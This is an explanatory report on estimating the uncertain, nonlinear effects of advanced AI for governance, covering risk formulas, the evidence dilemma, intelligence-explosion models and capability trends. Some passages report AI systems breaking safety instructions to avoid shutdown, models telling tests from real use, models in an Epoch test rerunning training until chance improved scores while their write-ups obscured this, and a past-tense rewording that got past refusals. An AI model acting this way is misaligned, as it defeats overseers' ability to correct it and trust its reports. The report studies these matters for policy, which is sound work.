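# Estimating the large, nonlinear and uncertain effects of advanced AI for governance

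## Why AI policy needs estimates of effects that have not happened yet

Estimating the effects of advanced AI means putting numbers, or at least defensible ranges, on the harms and benefits that the most capable AI systems may bring, so that governments and companies can set rules for those systems. Most of these systems are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, summarise research and answer medical questions. A growing number work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. By July 2026, over a billion people were using conversational AI every week, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 scientists and experts (United Nations, 2026).

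Researchers can already count some effects of AI, such as cases of fraud committed with it and breast cancers that radiologists found earlier by using it. But the effects that matter most in arguments about policy have mostly not happened yet, such as an epidemic engineered with AI's help or decades of medical progress in a few years. A regulator who wants to know how much to spend on preventing such an epidemic, or how much medical progress a strict rule would prevent, has no past cases to consult and must rely on estimates. Much of the dispute over AI policy is about how far to trust those estimates.

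### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which ordinary speech mixes up. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an AI model's ability to find flaws in other people's software. Harm is the damage that follows, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. Risk combines the size of each possible harm with its likelihood. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on two older accounts of risk. Kaplan and Garrick asked in 1981 what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 combines the probability of harm with its severity. Usage varies in other fields, and an economist may use "risk" to mean variability in either direction.

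Most published work on dangerous AI measures capability, for instance how well a model does on a test of hacking skill. Touzet and colleagues point out that such a score describes a hazard. A risk estimate must also account for who would use the capability, against whom, and how much damage they would do.

The simplest way to join the pieces is to multiply them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates separately how often someone sets a harmful chain of events going, how likely the chain is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also separates the number of attackers from the number of attacks each one launches. For an average year:

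expected loss = attempts per year × probability of success × damage per success

As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 criminal groups each try a certain attack five times a year, for a total of 1,000 attempts. If 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $10 million a year. Suppose an AI system then draws in more attackers and makes them more skilful, so that attempts and the success rate each rise by half, to 1,500 and 3%. The expected loss rises to $22.5 million a year, 2.25 times the original, because the two increases multiply.

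But an expected loss is an average, and it can hide most of what a regulator cares about. Suppose a second hazard involves one attempt a year, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success and $10 billion of damage if it succeeds. Its expected loss is also $10 million a year. The police can count the roughly twenty modest losses that ordinary attacks cause each year, but there is a 98% chance that twenty years of records would show no successful attack of the rarer kind. Both studies therefore do more than multiply single estimates together. They run Monte Carlo simulations, which draw the uncertain inputs at random many times to produce a distribution of results.

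Benefits can be estimated in the same way. According to the United Nations panel, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The number of people whose sight such a programme saves is roughly the number it screens, times the share in whom it catches the disease, times the share of those who then receive effective treatment. If that last share were zero, the programme would save nobody's sight, however accurate the model was. In India, treatment depended on a care network that existed before the software was introduced.

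### Three states of knowledge

The numbers used in these estimates vary in quality. Sometimes people know the probabilities approximately because they have counted how often an outcome occurs. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment on language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Anyone with the models and the questions can repeat the count. But such measurements are limited by what they test. The error-prone models scored about as well as more reliable ones on standard benchmarks, so an analyst who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the increase in errors despite having precise scores.

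In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a different condition, in which people can list the possible events but cannot justify any probabilities for them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies this idea, known as Knightian uncertainty, to AI. Loss of control is a fair example. People can describe a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it, but there is no track record from which to calculate a frequency. Some evidence is relevant, including laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid shutdown, but there is no accepted way to convert a count of these cases into a yearly probability of losing control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that there is "weak plausibility", but does not give the numerical estimate a regulator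 would like.

Not everyone accepts that Knightian uncertainty is a useful category. On the subjective view of probability, anyone who has to choose is already acting on some set of odds, and does better to write them down so that others can dispute them. That is a good reason to ask experts for numbers, but the numbers they give are still not measurements. *Dark Speculation* cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the view that regulators must treat Knightian uncertainty as a lasting condition of their work.

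Analysts have even less to work with when nobody has anticipated an event, because they cannot assign it a probability or include it in their calculations. The only examples we can give are events that were unanticipated in the past. For instance, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio and colleagues describe how researchers showed that putting a request into the past tense could get around the refusal. Testers who had not considered verb tense could not have estimated how often this would happen. Once someone had described the trick, they could measure how often it worked.

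*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) rightly separates uncertainty about what AI's effects will be from uncertainty about how likely they are, but seems to blur the distinction by using catastrophic risks to illustrate "unknown unknowns". People have already imagined an engineered epidemic, and a government can stockpile vaccines or screen orders for dangerous DNA without agreement on how likely one is. Preparation for a harm that nobody has imagined has to be general, such as monitoring, spare capacity, and institutions that can respond to something new. Structured exercises in imagination can identify some of these harms in advance.

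### The evidence dilemma

Waiting would reduce some of this ignorance, but AI systems change quickly while evidence about their effects builds up slowly. Policymakers must therefore choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They give the two mistakes roughly equal weight, since early action can entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, and delay can leave a society exposed. The United Nations panel uses the same term but puts more emphasis on the danger of delay, warning that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has gone. Neither body recommends a way to resolve the dilemma. Their accounts are also not independent, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and the panel's report cites the International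 AI Safety Report on this point.

The drawbacks of regulating too soon are easiest to see in rules about computing power. Some existing rules base a developer's risk management obligations on how much computation was used to train its model. Training computation was a reasonable proxy for risk while larger training runs were the main way to improve models. Developers have since made large gains by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, which a threshold on training computation does not measure. Because major legislation takes years to draft and pass, such a threshold can stay in force long after it has stopped being a good measure of risk.

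Early rules can also prevent benefits, which are harder to see than harms because no one can report a drug that was never discovered. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. A rule that held back such a system for lack of evidence would have harmed people whom no one could have identified. The United Nations panel similarly argues that banning all access to generative AI for minors would block useful applications in education and health care without protecting adults.

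Waiting for evidence can also allow harm. The same panel reports that at least 24% of American adults already use chatbots for therapy and companionship, well ahead of the evidence on whether they are safe, and that the documented results include serious harm. Some mistakes of this kind are also hard to correct. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall them, so if someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, every copy will still have it.

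Companies face the same choice. In 2025 several developers tested new models before release and could neither show nor rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They acted on this weak evidence by releasing the models with additional safeguards.

The risk of irreversible harm is a strong argument for regulating AI when the harm would be permanent and large, since a legislature can repeal a bad rule. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* stresses this kind of asymmetry in the possible losses, and treats further research as a safeguard in its own right. The argument is weaker as a general principle. Regulation can also cause irreversible harm, such as deaths from a delayed treatment, and rules become harder to repeal as they gain supporters. But a government that spends years on research alone has in practice chosen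 to wait. Waiting does not reliably protect the benefits of AI either, because misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption, as Bengio and colleagues note.

### Why drugs and aircraft are easier cases

Drugs and aircraft are the usual models for controlling a dangerous product without banning it. The United Nations panel notes that both industries have standardised testing by independent parties, which AI lacks. AI developers largely design their own safety tests and, apart from some legally required disclosures, choose which results governments see. Money and time could close much of this institutional gap, but other differences between AI and these industries are more fundamental.

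A regulator can judge a drug against the illness it treats, but general-purpose AI has no such fixed use. The same chatbot that edits a doctor's paperwork also answers questions from worried patients (about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness), and a wrong diagnosis does far more harm than a badly written form. Because products in medicine, finance and education are built on the same few models, one fault can appear in all of them at once.

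AI also changes faster than the rules that govern it. One study that the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If a law took two years to draft and pass and this trend held, leading systems could complete such tasks about 11 to 64 times as long when the law took effect as when drafting began. People can also adopt AI products quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far less time than it takes to study how a product affects its users.

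It is also harder to list what can go wrong with AI than with older technologies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear plant. Its engineers broke a complex failure into smaller events, such as component failures and human errors, estimated the probability of each and combined them. The method works in nuclear power and aerospace because people designed the parts and can specify how they fail. Nobody designs the inside of a large AI model that way. Training adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers to fit data, so developers have no blueprint that shows what the model will do. They cannot yet give a robust, quantified assurance that it will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Testing only partly makes up for this, because models, unlike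 aircraft parts, can increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

The effects of an AI model depend on how people and institutions respond to it, so even a perfect description of the model would not be enough to predict them. The United Nations panel cites American research that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish research that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel reads the contrast as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. The comparison is loose because the American figure covers a single age group, but the history of electricity also suggests that effects depend on adaptation. Electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. Adaptation also makes estimates harder to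 check later, because a published forecast about AI can change what employers, criminals and regulators do. If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning may look mistaken afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit already call on developers of the most advanced systems to assess large-scale risks, but largely leave the method open. The code of practice that accompanies the European law is more specific and calls for companies to model and estimate such risks with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define the phrase. Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts to discuss how to model these risks, and report no consensus on what the state of the art is.

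## How small changes in AI can produce disproportionate effects

An effect is nonlinear when its size is not proportional to the change that causes it. The expected-loss formula gave a mild example, in which the loss more than doubled when attempts and the success rate each rose by half. Advanced AI could have much more disproportionate effects. Some harms accelerate as capability grows, some attacks fail completely until the last obstacle is removed, and AI systems can help to build their successors. Many institutions also depend on the same few models, so they can fail together.

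### Harm that rises faster than capability

Suppose that the harm a model could do equals the cube of its capability, and that its capability is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Harm will be either 1 or 27, so expected harm is 14. An analyst who instead uses the average capability, 2, as a best guess and cubes it will get 8, little more than half the expected harm.

By Jensen's inequality, when a curve bends upward, the average of the outcomes is at least as large as the outcome at the average, and the gap widens with uncertainty. For example, if harm equals the cube of capability and average capability is 2, expected harm is 9.5 when capability is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5, but 32 when it is equally likely to be 0 or 4. Two analysts can therefore agree on the curve and the best guess for capability, yet differ more than threefold on expected harm because one is less certain about capability.

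The cube is an invented example, and there is no agreed unit of capability for plotting the real curve. Still, there are reasons to expect the curve to bend upward over some range. If a cyberattack closes one hospital, ambulances drive to the next one. If it closes every hospital in a city, they have nowhere to go, so the tenth closure probably causes more deaths than the first. Damage that grows like this can also produce heavy-tailed losses, in which a few extreme events make up most of the total.

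Benefits, by contrast, often have diminishing returns. Suppose AI screening will find either 1,000 or 3,000 people with a treatable eye disease, with equal probability, and local surgeons can treat 2,000. If screening found the average number, 2,000, everyone would be treated. But the surgeons will treat either 1,000 or 2,000 people, which averages 1,500, so an estimate based on the average number of patients is too optimistic. Some benefits can instead have increasing returns for a while, as with vaccination, because each vaccinated person also protects others.

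### Thresholds

Many attacks succeed only if every step succeeds. An attacker who can complete nine of ten steps but not the tenth will always fail. If an AI model gives that attacker a 50% chance of completing the tenth step, the attack's probability of success rises from zero to 50%, even though the model has supplied only one skill.

A chain of steps can behave in much the same way when no step is impossible. If each of ten independent steps works half the time, the whole chain works about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% reliability per step, the chain works 35% of the time, and at 99% it works 90% of the time. Raising each step's reliability from 50% to 99% therefore makes the chain succeed about 900 times as often. The same arithmetic applies to useful work, so an AI agent that runs a ten-step laboratory procedure is close to worthless at 50% reliability per step and valuable at 99%.

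A regulator who looks only at separate test scores may therefore get little warning. The jump is sharpest when few people are attempting an attack and all of them lack the same skill. When thousands of criminals lack different skills, a new model completes the chain for only some of them, so the number of successful attacks can rise gradually. Defenders can also exploit the chain, since they need to block only one step. Screening orders for dangerous DNA is an attempt to block one.

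Defenders will have better AI too, so the effect on security depends on which side gains more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws to study what happens when both sides invest more. In both kinds of conflict, growing investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

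A simplified calculation shows how this can happen in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, each with the same probability of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs every flaw he finds. If that probability is 1%, the attacker can expect about one usable flaw, because the defender will almost certainly have missed it. At 50%, the attacker can expect 25. At 99%, the number falls back to about one, because the defender has repaired nearly everything. As AI tools improve both sides' searches equally, the program becomes less safe at first and then safer.

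Because the direction of the effect changes, a few years of rising losses would not show that losses will keep rising. But losses will fall only if people install repairs, and a hospital with old equipment may never do so. Biology may also follow a different curve, because a vaccine takes time to make and distribute however quickly someone designs it.

History does not help much in choosing between these possibilities. The essay *Thoughts on the offense-defense balance rarely changes* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attack and defence, although some people take the lack of a clear long-run trend in deaths as evidence that the balance rarely changes. The objection seems right, because deaths might not rise if attack became easier and governments responded by avoiding wars.

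### AI that speeds up AI research

The most disputed source of nonlinearity is the use of AI to improve AI. Better models do more research, which produces even better models. But discoveries become harder to make once researchers have found the easy ones.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, compares the two forces with a single number, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research ever done on it. The paper considers a future in which AI systems do all AI research and the stock of computer chips stays fixed. If software became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers.

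Let I stand for cumulative research, starting from 1. Software quality is then I to the power r, and research proceeds in proportion to software quality:

rate of growth of I = I^r

Small differences in r lead to very different results:

| Time | I if r = 0.8 | I if r = 1 | I if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
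| 5 | 32 | 148 | unbounded |

When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, each doubling of software takes longer than the last. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. No real quantity becomes infinite, because r would fall towards zero as software approached physical limits. It is hard to estimate r at the top of the table, where the three cases are still so close together that noisy data could hardly separate them.

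Progress could be very fast even with r below 1. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. If r were 3, the second doubling would take 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth fewer than 8.

### Estimates of r, and the shortage of computing power

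Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in human research with past growth in software efficiency. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI estimated a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields, as listed by Forethought, run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Forethought adjusted for improvements that these figures miss, and its best guess was between 1 and 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and the scenario assumes a fixed one.

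These estimates are less independent than they look. Forethought's follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, states that both papers draw heavily on a single 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues. In a comment on the follow-up, one reader complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that equations make such guesses look like measurements.

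*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, has since questioned both the data and the model. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers. This gave central estimates of r above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, all with wide margins. But counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from work on images, so they also measured effort by OpenAI's resources. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software in general roughly tripled each year. If computing counts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, these figures give an r just below 1.

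The main objection to an explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If computing has a weight of two-thirds in research input and its supply is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies that input by only the cube root of 2, an increase of 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides the effective value of r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. If extra thinking could not substitute for experiments at all, no value of r would be high enough for an explosion.

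Forethought anticipated this objection and replied that better software reduces the computing power experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also substitute for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If long training runs became the obstacle, developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. A thirtyfold gain might cut a run to a third of its length and leave a factor of ten for making the model bigger.

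This reply works to the extent that results from small experiments hold for the largest models. Sometimes they do, but Forethought concedes that many past discoveries may have come from working at scales nobody had tried before, which would not be possible with fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. This would provide better evidence than another calculation from the same historical data, but few organisations could afford to do it at full scale. In reality, the supply of chips is still growing, so acceleration is more likely than the fixed-hardware estimates suggest.

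### What forecasters expected and what tests have found

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025. They asked participants for the probability that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines bigger training runs with better algorithms. Training a model with twice the computation, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, counts as a fourfold increase.

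Eight experts on AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%. Ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. METR then asked both groups for forecasts that assumed a particular scenario would come true. When the scenario was that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. A scenario in which AI succeeded at tasks lasting a day made little difference to either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected it.

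The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year, was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold acceleration of AI did not close the gap. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to hold back change, an argument also made in debates about bottlenecks in the wider economy. The sample was very small, at eighteen people, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

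In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which reports a test close to what the forecasters had said would matter. Epoch gave two AI models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new training technique. It compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups obscured this.

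A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was probably trained on the human paper. It scored highest but still fell short of the original result, so having the idea was not the only difficulty. Tests of one technique on a handful of models are not conclusive, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. But METR had a similar result when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

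Research had nevertheless accelerated by then. After 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

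The two findings are compatible, because AI can speed up research without doing all of it. If people choose the ideas and models write the code, research as a whole speeds up much less than coding does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity.

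Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase in research labour from the doubling in the pace of AI progress. Better algorithms are only one contributor to that progress, so they must have been arriving two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product, so labour alone would have to increase four- to ninefold to produce this speed-up. Cotra guesses that the increase is now about tenfold, because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

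But Anthropic may also have bought more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that more productive researchers would have given the company a strong reason to do so. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If this is correct, rules that restrict computing power for research would slow the feedback more than METR's figure implies.

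Neither calculation shows whether r is above 1. A doubled pace means AI now contributes a great deal to research, but the speed-up could happen once and then fade. A speed-up that kept growing, after accounting for growth in computing power, would be evidence of an explosion.

### Shared failures and slow accumulation

Shared reliance on one AI model can also turn a modest fault into a large one, even without feedback. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of closing in a given week because its computer systems fail, and the region can cope with up to five closures at a time. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than five hospitals close together is about 1 in 1,900. If all the hospitals rely on one AI model and fail only when it does, the chance is 1 in 100, and all 100 close at once. The expected number of closures is one a week in both cases, and inspecting the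 hospitals one by one would not reveal the difference.

Damage can also build up over years. Most writing on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, concerns sudden catastrophes. The philosopher Toby Ord describes existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this focus overlooks a slower path, in which smaller social and ethical harms, none of which would look existential on its own, accumulate until they pass a critical threshold.

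Suppose, for illustration, that public trust in a country's institutions starts at 100 and that the institutions stop working when it falls to 50. If AI-assisted fraud and disinformation remove three points a year and repair restores two, the institutions last 50 years. If the damage rises by a third, to four points, they last 25. If it falls to two points, they last indefinitely. The result depends on the difference between damage and repair, so a small change in either can have a large effect.

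We don't know whether real institutions behave like this. They also adapt, and a wave of fraud may lead banks to build defences they would not otherwise have paid for. Kasirzadeh's argument shows that this path is possible, but not how likely it is. It still gives analysts a reason to ask whether institutions recover between harms, which a list of separate risks leaves out.

### Consequences for estimation

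Monte Carlo simulation works well when harm is a nonlinear function of capability, because it calculates harm across the whole range of possible capabilities instead of at one best guess. It works poorly when r is uncertain. Suppose an analyst considers 0.8 and 1.2 equally likely. Using the average, 1, gives 148 at time 5, but the average of the two outcomes is unbounded because the outcome for 1.2 is infinite. Physical limits would make that outcome finite, but it would still be large enough to dominate the average, and nobody can estimate it well. Reporting the outcome for each value separately is more useful, as is monitoring whether successive doublings of software are taking more or less time.

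Estimating threshold effects requires different evidence, including trials of complete attacks and a record of which steps still stop attackers. Estimating the effects of shared failures requires information that a company may not have about its own customers, such as how many hospitals in a region use products built on the same model. For harms that accumulate slowly, the missing figure is usually how fast the damage is repaired. A government could receive ten assessments, each correctly describing a small yearly harm, and still not know whether its institutions could withstand all ten harms together.

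## Extrapolating trends in AI capability

The most direct way to forecast AI capabilities is to measure how they have improved so far and assume that they will keep improving at the same rate. An analyst chooses a measure of capability, plots successive models by release date, fits a curve to the points, extends it to a future year and states the margin of error. Published margins usually account for noise in the measurements, but rarely for the possibility that the analyst has chosen the wrong curve or that whatever drove past progress will speed up or run out.

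Extrapolation does not require a theory of why AI improves, so an analyst can use it without estimating r or settling the argument about computing power. But without such a theory, extrapolation cannot show that the rate of progress is about to change.

### Three measures of progress

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. In the second stage, which now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, developers train the model on tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

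Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 10 has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it 1 in 5 has a loss of 1.6. Perplexity converts the loss into the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between, which is 10 for the first model and 5 for the second.

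Between 2020 and 2022 researchers established that loss falls along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as training computation grows:

loss = E + A / C^a

C is the amount of computation, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never perfectly predictable, and A and a are constants that developers estimate from small models. If a is 0.05, ten times the computation removes 11% of the loss above E. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left, so the curve flattens.

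Loss has no everyday meaning, so METR proposed a measure in units of human labour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on every task, fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

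A fixed set of tasks stops being informative once models can do nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks (37, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using the values that best fit all the known scores. It can then compare a new model with an old one even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided enough other models were tested on benchmarks from both sets.

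None of the three scales has natural units. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. Whether progress looks steady therefore depends partly on the scale, since a trend that is straight on one scale may bend on another.

### Seven months or four

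METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon t months later is:

horizon = 5 hours × 2^(t/d)

| Months after November 2025 | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
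|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| 24 | 54 hours | 320 hours |
| 36 | 177 hours | 2,560 hours |

After three years, the slower trend gives a horizon of about a month of full-time work and the faster one about 15 months. The choice of trend has less effect on when the horizon reaches a given length. It would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in five years on the slower trend and in just under three on the faster. Giving a government these dates may be more useful, since it has to prepare.

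An error in the starting point matters much less. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, but starting from the top of that range would bring every date forward by only five to eight months.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 196 days for models since 2019, 131 for those since 2023 and 89 for those since 2024. Before METR revised its tasks, the last two figures were 165 and 109, so changing the tests made progress look faster. The longest tasks are also the least well measured. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take them eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

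*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, treating the time humans need for each task as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is reassuring, because the doubling time matters more for a long forecast. However, the check could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

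Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models made the easier gain between 2023 and early 2025. This may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but not the fast growth after models passed one hour.

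Forecasters must also choose the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply. It did not use a curve that levels off, because the data showed no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about where it will flatten.

### How the extrapolations have fared

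The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., February 2026) noted that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, and projected that they would complete tasks of several days by 2030 if the trend continued. This is close to the result of the slower doubling time of seven months, which would turn half an hour into 58 hours, or about seven working days, over four years. Doubling every four months would give a full working year. The report also considered it plausible that progress would stall or accelerate dramatically.

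In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that AI's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She explained her reasoning in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she raised this because recent progress looked faster, and she put only a 20% chance on more than about 40. Within weeks of the forecast, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The uncertainty range was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the tasks in the test.

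METR has since added much longer tasks, and published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is 40 hours, which matches the four-month trend in the table after a year. The seven-month trend gives about 16 hours.

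So models reached several-day tasks more than three years before 2030. The comparison somewhat overstates the Safety Report's error, because its half-hour baseline was for tasks that agents complete reliably, while METR's usual horizon requires success only half the time. Even so, the long-run average was too slow, and Cotra's upward adjustment was too small.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tested for acceleration more formally, fitting several curves to four measures of capability and comparing how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

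The best score on the Epoch index has risen about twice as fast since mid-to-late 2024 as it did before, but this trend can mislead because different companies hold the record at different times. A recent note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer, looks at the companies separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The note suggests that both companies got a one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, Anthropic's later speed-up is weak evidence that AI is accelerating its own development.

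### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In late 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it was released in February 2025. OpenAI's own figures later gave the headlines some support, since they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

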